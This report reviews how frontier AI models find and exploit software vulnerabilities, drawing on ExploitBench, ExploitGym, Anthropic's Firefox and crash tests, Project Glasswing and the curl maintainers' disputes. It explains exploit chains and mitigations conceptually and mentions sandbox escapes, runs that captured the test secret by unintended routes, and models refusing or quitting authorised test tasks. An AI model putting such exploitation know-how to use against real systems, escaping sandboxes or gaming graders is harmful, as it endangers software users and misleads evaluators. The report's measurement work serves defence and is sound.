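# How quickly frontier AI models turn software vulnerabilities into exploits, and how governments measure it

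## What separates finding a vulnerability from exploiting it?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what the software's security rules forbid. An exploit is working code that uses such a flaw to breach security, for example by running unauthorised commands on another person's computer. An attacker needs both, but finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit take different skills. Much of the confusion about what AI can do comes from treating the two tasks as one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore starts by distinguishing discovery, which means spotting a weakness, from exploit development, which means using a known weakness to get unauthorised behaviour out of the program.

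Frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, can now both find and exploit vulnerabilities, though they became good at finding them first. Three government bodies matter most here. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is its nearest counterpart. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on defending themselves.

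The danger a vulnerability poses depends partly on who knows about it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about or have not yet fixed. Once they publish a fix, called a patch, it becomes an N-day, which is publicly known but still present on every machine where the patch has not been installed. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on the systems that need it. Publicly known vulnerabilities are usually listed in a standard catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each entry is called a CVE.

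Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that N-days are in some ways a greater worry than zero-days, because the patch shows an attacker where the flaw was. Machines without the update are protected only by the time it takes to build an exploit, which has historically been days to weeks per flaw for a skilled researcher. If a model can do it much faster, the patch gap becomes more dangerous even when nobody has found a new flaw, so researchers have begun to time models on published patches.

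### From a flaw to an attack

In one common kind of mistake, a program copies data from outside, such as a picture, into a fixed-size block of memory. Under some rare condition, the copy runs past the end of the block and overwrites whatever is next to it. C and C++ allow this error, and most operating systems and browsers rely heavily on those languages.

The process starts with a suspicion, when a person or a model reading the code finds no apparent check on the size of the picture. This proves very little, because an earlier part of the program may already reject oversized pictures, or outside data may never reach that line.

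A suspected vulnerability is confirmed when someone produces an input that makes the program fail, called a proof of concept (PoC). For memory errors, the check is nearly automatic, because standard tools can monitor a running program and flag any memory access outside the permitted area. A PoC shows that the flaw is real and that outside data can reach it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this doesn't establish whether an attacker could use the flaw to do harm.

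A crash can be harmful in itself. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic released in April 2026 to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. But attackers usually want more than a crash, and many crashes lead no further. The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a very widely used video library, that lets an attacker write a few stray bytes, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, for *ExploitGym*, a test of exploit building. They told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of these would let an attacker run code if the usual defences were off.

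Partial control begins when the failure stops being random. In the example, the attacker can now choose what the overflowing data overwrites, or read a value that the program should have kept private. Security researchers call such an ability a primitive. A single flaw often permits only one forbidden action, either reading or writing, and neither is much use alone when all defences are on. ExploitBench, an academic test that Cheng and colleagues describe, scores sixteen separate capabilities in this middle stage.

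A working exploit causes a breach that a tester can check directly. Testers usually hide a secret where the rules make it unreachable and see whether the exploit retrieves it. Success proves that a breach is possible on that build of the software with those defences in place. The same exploit may fail elsewhere, because exploits often depend on the exact system they were written for.

In one case from Wang and colleagues, the starting input crashed only a debugging version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On the ordinary version it produced a harmless error message, which a busy maintainer might well have left for later. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, developed that input into a complete exploit while the standard defences were off, but could not do so after the researchers switched them back on.

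An attacker with a reliable exploit still has to choose targets that run the vulnerable version, get the exploit to them, achieve something once inside, and avoid detection throughout. Tests of exploit building cover almost none of this. Tests on simulated networks cover more, and outside testers ran Mythos Preview on some, but those networks lacked much of the defensive tooling that real ones have. Anthropic accordingly limited its conclusion in the model's system card (the technical report that a developer publishes with a release), saying that the model could attack small company networks with weak security, no active defences and little monitoring.

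### Why exploitation is harder

A reviewer can notice a missing size check without knowing where anything sits in memory while the program runs, but whoever writes the exploit has to know this exactly. Wang and colleagues present this as the main difference between their test and earlier ones, which mostly required reasoning about source code. An exploit depends on the running program's state at a particular instant, which changes with the version, the settings and whatever else the machine is doing. Exploits are hardest to write for the kernel, the core of an operating system, because other processes keep rearranging the same memory, some flaws depend on timing that the attacker cannot fully control, and a failed attempt leaves few clues about what went wrong.

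Finding a vulnerability also tolerates failure better than exploiting one. Anthropic's researchers search for flaws by running many copies of a model, each on a different file, and it hardly matters if most of them find nothing. Repeated attempts help with exploits too, but each step within an attempt depends on the previous one, so a wrong assumption early on can waste all the work that follows.

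Mitigations are built-in defences that make a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. One common mitigation shuffles the positions of code and data in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite something does not know what they are overwriting. Another, a sandbox, confines part of a program so that an attacker who takes it over does not gain control of the rest of the machine. With these defences in place, one flaw is seldom enough. The attacker may need one flaw to learn where code and data are in memory and another to change them. An exploit chain combines several exploits or steps to reach a goal that none of them reaches alone.

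Carlini and colleagues report that in nearly a dozen cases Mythos Preview chained two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities into a working Linux kernel exploit, which let it go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. It also found kernel flaws that a remote attacker could trigger, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. The researchers attribute this to the kernel's layered defences.

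How long mitigations will hold is disputed. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that put up a hard barrier from those that mainly make an attacker's work tedious, and they expect the second kind to lose much of its value because a model can work through tedious steps at scale. That seems right but incomplete. When Wang and colleagues re-ran the successful attempts from their test with standard defences enabled, most of the exploits stopped working. Some still worked, which shows that the strongest models can adapt, but the defences did much more than slow the models down.

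An exploit must also work reliably, because an attacker may get only one try against a real target. A PoC that succeeds one time in twenty is still a good PoC. Cheng and colleagues note that stability is often critical in the exploits that people buy and sell. In their example, the publicly known exploits for a V8 flaw worked only by chance, while Mythos Preview produced one that succeeded almost every time. A test that counts a single success as a pass will not distinguish between them.

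### What defenders gain from exploits

Defenders also have good reasons to want exploits, mostly because they have far more bug reports than they have time to handle.

First, an exploit gives them a better idea of how severe a flaw is. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that lets anyone on the internet take over a machine running a certain file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have concluded from the source code that a standard mitigation made the flaw harmless. The model's exploit showed that the mitigation did not apply to that piece of code. A team that ranked its bugs only by reading the code could have given this one a low priority.

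Exploits also affect which bugs people patch first. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies with early access to Mythos Preview, both noted that the model could chain low-severity bugs into a high-severity exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. Exploits also reduce false alarms. Cloudflare saw few from the model, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, since a working exploit shows that a reported weakness is real.

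A failed attempt reveals much less about whether a flaw is exploitable than a successful one does. Wang and colleagues found that some models often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit, and that even the best model missed some flaws that another could exploit. Defenders therefore take a risk if they lower a bug's priority because one model failed to exploit it.

### The Firefox comparison

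Anthropic's work on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, gives the clearest published view of the gap between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. Scores on any such test depend partly on the harness and the token budget. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its actions and records the result. The token budget caps how much text the model may process or produce during one attempt; some tests limit the number of turns or hours instead. These limits matter because the strongest models keep improving when the limits are raised. In the outside tests of Mythos Preview, performance was still rising when the model reached its token limit.

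Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, first tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, then a current Anthropic model, could rediscover old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data, so the team had it search the current version of Firefox for unreported ones. Its first finding took twenty minutes. Over two weeks, the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, which yielded 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025.

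Next they asked the same model to exploit what it had found. To pass, it had to read and write a file on the target system, as an attacker would. They ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded in two cases. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that finding a flaw was about ten times cheaper than exploiting it, and that this gave defenders the advantage for now, though they doubted it would last very long.

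The gap between finding flaws and exploiting them lasted about a month. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had built 181 working exploits for the same Firefox flaws and reached partial control in 29 further attempts. According to Anthropic's system card, there were 250 attempts in total, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded 72% of the time, while its predecessor had almost always failed. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not train it for this, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

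The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, and nearly all of them used the same two bugs, which the model picked repeatedly from different starting points. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. That is a real advance, but a much smaller one than the gap between 181 successes and two. The success rate is still informative, because attackers also have to choose the most promising bug, but it is weak evidence of how many of Firefox's flaws the model could exploit. Both versions of the test also left out the browser's sandbox, so none of these runs amounts to a takeover of the browser as people use it.

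Anthropic has kept using the test, and published newer scores in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Full exploits | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 in several hundred attempts | not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 of 250 | 210 of 250 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 of 250 | 218 of 250 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 of 250 | 245 or more of 250 |

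When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it described the model as better than earlier models at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In the table, Opus 5 gained partial control nearly as often as Mythos 5 did but turned far fewer of those attempts into a finished exploit.

A second Anthropic test supports the same conclusion. It gives a model an entry point into fully patched open-source software, with no hint about where a flaw might be, and scores how far the model gets. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found a flaw in roughly 80% of trials, but Mythos 5.1 gained full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. The rates of finding flaws may be similar partly because that part of the test has become too easy for these models, as the Anthropic researchers chose entry points where crashes were already known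 to exist. The test still distinguishes the models by how well they exploit flaws.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without the filters that block harmful cyber requests in the public version. The scores therefore measure what the model can do, which is more than an ordinary user could get it to do. The tests also used a stripped-down browser component, and frontier AI has since gone further. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five attack chains that an unreleased model had built against widely used software. One of them runs code remotely on a Linux machine without any action by its user.

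Nearly all of these figures come from a company testing its own models, but outside analysis by Epoch AI supports the findings on exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. It was less sure that the model was a big advance in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and spending on the search had jumped at the same time.

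## How good are frontier models at finding vulnerabilities?

It is harder to measure how well a model finds new vulnerabilities than how well it exploits known ones. An exploit either works or it doesn't, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a codebase contains. A model that reports ten real vulnerabilities may have found nearly all of them or only a small fraction, and a model that reports none may have missed them all or searched code that had none.

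The number of vulnerabilities a model finds also depends on how much is spent on the search. Carlini and colleagues ran a model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000, which produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old crash flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but they note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Another thousand runs might well have found more. A vulnerability count is therefore weak evidence about a model unless the cost of the search is reported with it.

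When the total number of flaws in a piece of code is unknown, testers can instead give a model old code with a published flaw, but the model may remember the answer. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026), a paper on an open-source tool that searches for vulnerabilities with language models, warns that the standard collections of flawed code probably appear in training data. In one of them, the Juliet Test Suite, the file names reveal the type of flaw.

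Other tests have become too easy. In one, models must find and exploit flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract Anthropic tested it on. In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that no benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to distinguish the best models.

The closest substitute is Anthropic's crash test on open-source software. An earlier version gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. In the two mildest categories of crash, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 and Mythos Preview caused 595. Anthropic later scored models by how often they triggered a crash. Opus 4.8 scored 61.5%, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%. Each model had the same number of runs, so these figures are some evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws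 than the Opus models. They don't show how much better it was for the money, because it also cost more to run.

### Project Glasswing and the rise in CVEs

Most of the other evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched alongside Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The project gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software early access to the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could fix their code before attackers had a similar model.

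Anthropic wrote in a May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI looked for the effect in public records by counting high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these totals to keep growing, because flaws often enter the catalogue some time after they are discovered.

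Glasswing gave participants a better model, but also a large amount of free computation and a reason to use it on code they might otherwise have left alone, so the timing doesn't show how much the model itself contributed. OpenAI's own programme, Daybreak, also added to the total. The same organisations would surely have found many flaws with Opus 4.6 if they had used as much computation, but nobody knows how many. Separating the two causes would require running an old and a new model over the same code with the same harness and budget. Monthly CVE totals don't provide that comparison, and neither do Mozilla's figures, because the searches differed as well as the models.

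Some partners credited more than one model. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a company's own systems) in under three weeks. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was perhaps as good at finding vulnerabilities as an elite human researcher, but cautioned that the partners had received free credits and were not neutral.

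Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He rejected the idea that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models did, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its totals without seeing the details. Anthropic withheld the details to follow a software industry convention that gives maintainers up to 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. That is a good reason, but withholding them left outsiders with little to check in the first few months.

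### The dispute over curl

The best public check comes from curl, a data-transfer tool and code library with more than 20 billion installations. Its maintainers publish their security decisions. They had already used several AI scanners on the code, which led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), wrote that someone with access to Mythos Preview had scanned curl's code for the project. Stenberg had expected a long list, but the report listed only five vulnerabilities as confirmed. After several hours of work, the curl security team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg described three of the others as false positives and the fourth as an ordinary bug, though Epoch AI counted all four as false positives. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that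 the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", but stressed that modern AI tools in general find far more than older code analysers.

Epoch AI took the result to mean that earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. That was a reasonable reading in June, but it fits poorly with curl's next release, which fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026), a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, says it discovered six of them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) repeated that count.

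In late August Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security also had no findings. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes how AISLE then ran its system and submitted 29 reports, six of which became low-severity CVEs within days. In October the project fixed another 22 vulnerabilities in a single release. One was rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*), and curl had published only two others at that level since 2021. By November the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

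Curl still had many undiscovered flaws in May, so the finding of one flaw understated how much remained. Even when tools from two frontier laboratories found nothing in August, that didn't show the code was clean. These results don't establish that AISLE has the better model, because the company uses a range of models, at times including Anthropic's, along with its own software for choosing targets and checking results. Fort's comparison also comes from a competitor and doesn't account for differences in what the searches cost.

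### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE had made a broader argument in April, days after Anthropic's announcement. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), recognised the FreeBSD flaw that lets an outsider take over a machine. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one model worked it out fully. Fort concluded that the surrounding system matters more than the model, and that a defender can do well by running cheap models over everything instead of one expensive model in a few places.

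The tests support a weaker claim, because picking out the right function for a model to examine is already most of the search. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, contains more than 15,000 functions, so a model that raised a false alarm on one in ten would produce more than 1,500 false alarms. Fort acknowledged that the experiments didn't test whether models could find vulnerabilities unaided.

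At a reader's suggestion, Fort at AISLE then gave six of the models a fixed version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, although every model had detected the real flaw every time. Only one model was right throughout. A model that reports a vulnerability in both versions has shown very little understanding of the flaw. Fort said this is why the rest of the system has to filter what the model reports.

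Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the distinction more directly. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, objected that AISLE's prompts had described how the flaws worked. It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. In eight attempts per model, none gave a fully correct answer for either flaw. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the three leading American models all identified the FreeBSD flaw every time. For the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave a fully correct answer in one of eight attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

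This is good evidence that recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it, but it doesn't show that only Mythos Preview could have found these two. Eight attempts is few compared with the thousand runs Anthropic did on OpenBSD. In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, AISLE had small models scan a whole codebase without telling them where to look. It reported that they repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, along with new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed, but in OpenBSD it had only unconfirmed candidates. Vidoc Security also argued that public models could already do this work, but it claimed only that they could reproduce Mythos Preview's findings "or at least get meaningful traction" on them, which could include partial results. Much cheaper models could probably have found the straightforward FreeBSD flaw in the spring of 2026, but there is little evidence that they could have found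 the subtle OpenBSD one.

### False positives

Someone has to spend time on every reported vulnerability, so the share of reports that are wrong matters almost as much as the number that are right. That share depends heavily on what counts as wrong, as Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* shows unusually clearly. In November 2026, OSS-Scanner, an opt-in Anthropic service that scans open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three weren't bugs. Following the advice in the last report would have created the vulnerability it described.

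Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified a vulnerability. The scanner's accuracy was therefore 91% if all real problems count, or 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Part of this gap arose because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year.

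By 2 November, Anthropic's open-source scanning had produced 37,966 candidates, which its *About this dashboard* defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that no one has yet checked. According to Anthropic, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and judged 94.2% to be valid. The rate for the rest could be quite different, because Carlini and colleagues explained in April that they sent the most severe candidates for review first. The bottleneck comes later in the process. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629.

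Maintainers have also rated the findings as less severe than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws in September. Among the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In April, by contrast, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers know how people use their software, which may explain some of the difference. The lower ratings from maintainers weaken Epoch AI's suggestion that better judgement of severity was one of Mythos Preview's main advantages.

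Garrity also questioned Anthropic's rate of valid findings because the ledger listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones, 245 against 202. This inference is weaker, because more than two thousand other entries were still waiting for a fix, and withdrawing a bad report is usually quicker than repairing code. The ledger also includes reports that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers without review by an outside firm.

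### How exploits improve the search

The kind of flaw explains much of the variation in these rates. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because they are easy to confirm. All 112 of the earlier Firefox reports were genuine, and the FFmpeg search produced no false positives. Curl has fewer memory errors. Only 14 of its 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 came from mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented, and the May report from Mythos Preview listed no memory errors. Many other mistakes never cause a crash, so no standard tool detects them.

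For those flaws, a working exploit can provide the missing check. Korda and Evron ran their tool on eight open-source projects with two older models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tool first flagged 376 pieces of code as potentially vulnerable, and 190 remained after the model had to describe how a realistic attacker could use each one. Automatically generated exploit tests then reproduced 144 of these, so the two steps eliminated about 62% of the original candidates. The whole exercise cost $1,461. A model also wrote the tests, so a successful test is weaker evidence than a maintainer's judgment.

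The two abilities therefore reinforce each other. A model that is good at writing exploits can use them to rule out its bad guesses, and each confirmed flaw is a better starting point for the next exploit. However, this check can also reject real flaws. Of the 46 findings that Korda and Evron's tests failed to reproduce, 24 were inconclusive and eight ended in errors, so some may well be real. Semgrep warns that a team that accepts only findings with a working exploit will discard genuine vulnerabilities.

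### Results from autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Scores on the older crash test are already near the maximum, so flaws that don't cause crashes may be a better place to look for further progress. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. The researchers compared four ways of using models to find such bugs and found that the simplest worked best. They used historical bugs and also searched for zero-days. Tests like these are harder to score because someone has to work out the unwritten rules.

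Finding vulnerabilities in less closely examined software does not require anything close to a frontier model. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in six hours with two free models. The flaw was in a WordPress website add-on with more than 40,000 active installations. An outside security company validated the report within a day, and the flaw now has a CVE. Otto avoided Linux, which thousands of researchers already examine.

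## How often can models turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit?

In tests of exploit building, researchers choose a vulnerability, give it to the model and check whether its exploit works. The results vary widely. As of May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had exploited 51% of the vulnerabilities in one academic test, ExploitBench, and 17% of those in another, ExploitGym. The two teams chose different kinds of vulnerabilities, left different mitigations on and allowed different numbers of attempts, so neither percentage means much without those details.

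### From crashes to exploits

In an earlier test, CyberGym, models only had to crash a program, not build a working exploit. A team at UC Berkeley released it in 2025 with 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 large software projects, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). The model reads a description of a flaw and has to write a proof of concept (PoC) that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one.

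Scores rose quickly, from an initial 17.9% to above 90% for recent systems, according to *POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Better harnesses account for some of the rise. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 68.7% in one harness and 84.0% in another. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished.

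A perfect score on CyberGym would not show whether an attacker could use the crashes. Two groups set out to test that in early 2026. Zhun Wang had worked on CyberGym, and Nico Schiller was building a prototype exploitation test at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. They learned that their teams had the same plan when one of CyberGym's developers gave a talk at Schiller's institute, which led to ExploitGym. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench.

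Both tests run the exploit and look for its effect. Some researchers use an easier method, in which a language model reads the exploit and grades it. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to grade exploits from 17 models against eight criteria. A grader that only reads code can give a high score to an exploit that doesn't work, so these scores are much weaker evidence.

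### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested nine models on 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. These are hard enough to exploit that Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each one against the deployed version. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action. The usual mitigations stay on, including V8's sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects.

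The test divides exploitation into sixteen capabilities in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers cover running the flawed code (two capabilities), triggering the flaw (three), gaining partial control inside the sandbox (four), reading and writing memory outside the sandbox (five), and taking over the program and running the attacker's own code (two). Cheng and colleagues compare that last step to taking control of an entire browser tab.

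A program, not a human or language model, checks every capability by running the submission. It does this three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. These checks matter because the flaws are public and a model might remember a published exploit. In the main version of the test, 429 submissions relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out memorisation, and they saw models draw on known techniques much as a human researcher would.

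The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage at least once in three attempts. All nine models could run the flawed code for at least 38 of the flaws.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Partial control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Full code execution | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
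| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

A ladder is more informative than a single pass mark at either end. If the test had counted only crashes, Mythos Preview would have beaten GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27, which looks like a moderate lead. Counting only full code execution would have left eight models tied at zero, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro gained partial control on 16 flaws and Haiku 4.5 on none. The ladder also shows that the stronger public models got stuck at the edge of V8's sandbox.

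The figure of 21 flaws that Cheng and colleagues publicised for Mythos Preview combines two versions of the test. The model gained full code execution on 18 flaws in the first version and 16 in the second, which added automatic reminders to continue if it stopped early and to wrap up when its turns were running out. It must have exploited 13 flaws in both versions for the total to be 21. The 51% success rate therefore comes from six attempts per flaw, and the rate for three attempts without reminders is 44%.

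No other model gained full code execution in either version, but GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Using Codex also cut the mean cost of an attempt to $10. By 18 May the public leaderboard listed two such flaws for GPT-5.5, according to a blog post also called *ExploitBench* (2026). Brumley wrote in a post for the security company Bugcrowd that GPT-5.5 bypassed the V8 sandbox about half the time. The paper doesn't support this, since GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on at most two of the 41 flaws in any version.

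Perhaps the public models just needed more time. Lee and Brumley think not, because failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left instead of bunching at the limit. The reminders offer some further evidence. They raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained partial control from 13 to 22, but did nothing for its ability to get outside the sandbox. Persistence helped with the middle of the ladder and not with the top. (Reminders don't help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors.)

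The type of flaw also affected the strongest model's results less. Public models did best on flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact code format that web pages use alongside JavaScript, and made little progress on flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Mythos Preview exploited both types. In one case it carried out a plan that Lee and the person who wrote a public exploit for the same flaw had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

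Running Mythos Preview on the main version cost about $25,000, at $204 an attempt, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. On the one flaw that both leading models exploited, Mythos Preview's median cost was $43, and GPT-5.5 in Codex cost $17.80.

The leaderboard summarizes these results as the average share of the sixteen capabilities that a model demonstrates, and Epoch AI plots the same number. On 18 May, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 with reminders, and GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 5.51. The lowest capabilities are very easy to demonstrate, because the patch shows where the flaw is and often includes a test that triggers it, whereas almost no model escaped the sandbox. A score of 5.51 therefore doesn't mean that a model is a third of the way to an exploit. The average is fine for ranking models, but the counts in each tier are a much better guide to the danger.

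### ExploitGym

ExploitGym is larger and more varied. Wang and colleagues took its 898 vulnerabilities from ordinary user programs (520), the Linux kernel (193) and V8 (185). The model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and a PoC that triggers it, but not the patch. It gets one attempt of up to two hours, in the harness its developer recommends. For the main results, the researchers turned off the safeguards and the mitigations.

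To succeed, the model must retrieve a newly generated secret string by running code it has no permission to run. An AI agent acting as judge must also conclude, from the record of the attempt, that the exploit used the intended flaw. Attempts that reach the string another way don't count, nor do those that reproduce a known public exploit.

| Model | Intended flaw exploited | String captured by any route | Intended flaw exploited with mitigations on |
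|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited more flaws than GPT-5.5 in user programs (107 to 71) and V8 (38 to 27). GPT-5.5 led on the Linux kernel (22 to 12), the category that Wang and colleagues consider the strongest sign of advanced ability. No other model produced more than one kernel exploit. The two models had only 91 successes in common, so someone with access to both could have exploited 186 flaws.

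Some of the low scores reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but it often gave up early, spending an average of 14 minutes on each flaw compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 gained partial control of V8 on 12 of 41 flaws. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks outright on safety grounds.

The leading model, Mythos Preview, was also set up slightly differently. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Nobody has published a run without the file, so its effect is unknown. It seems unlikely to explain the whole 37-flaw lead over GPT-5.5, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the exact margin.

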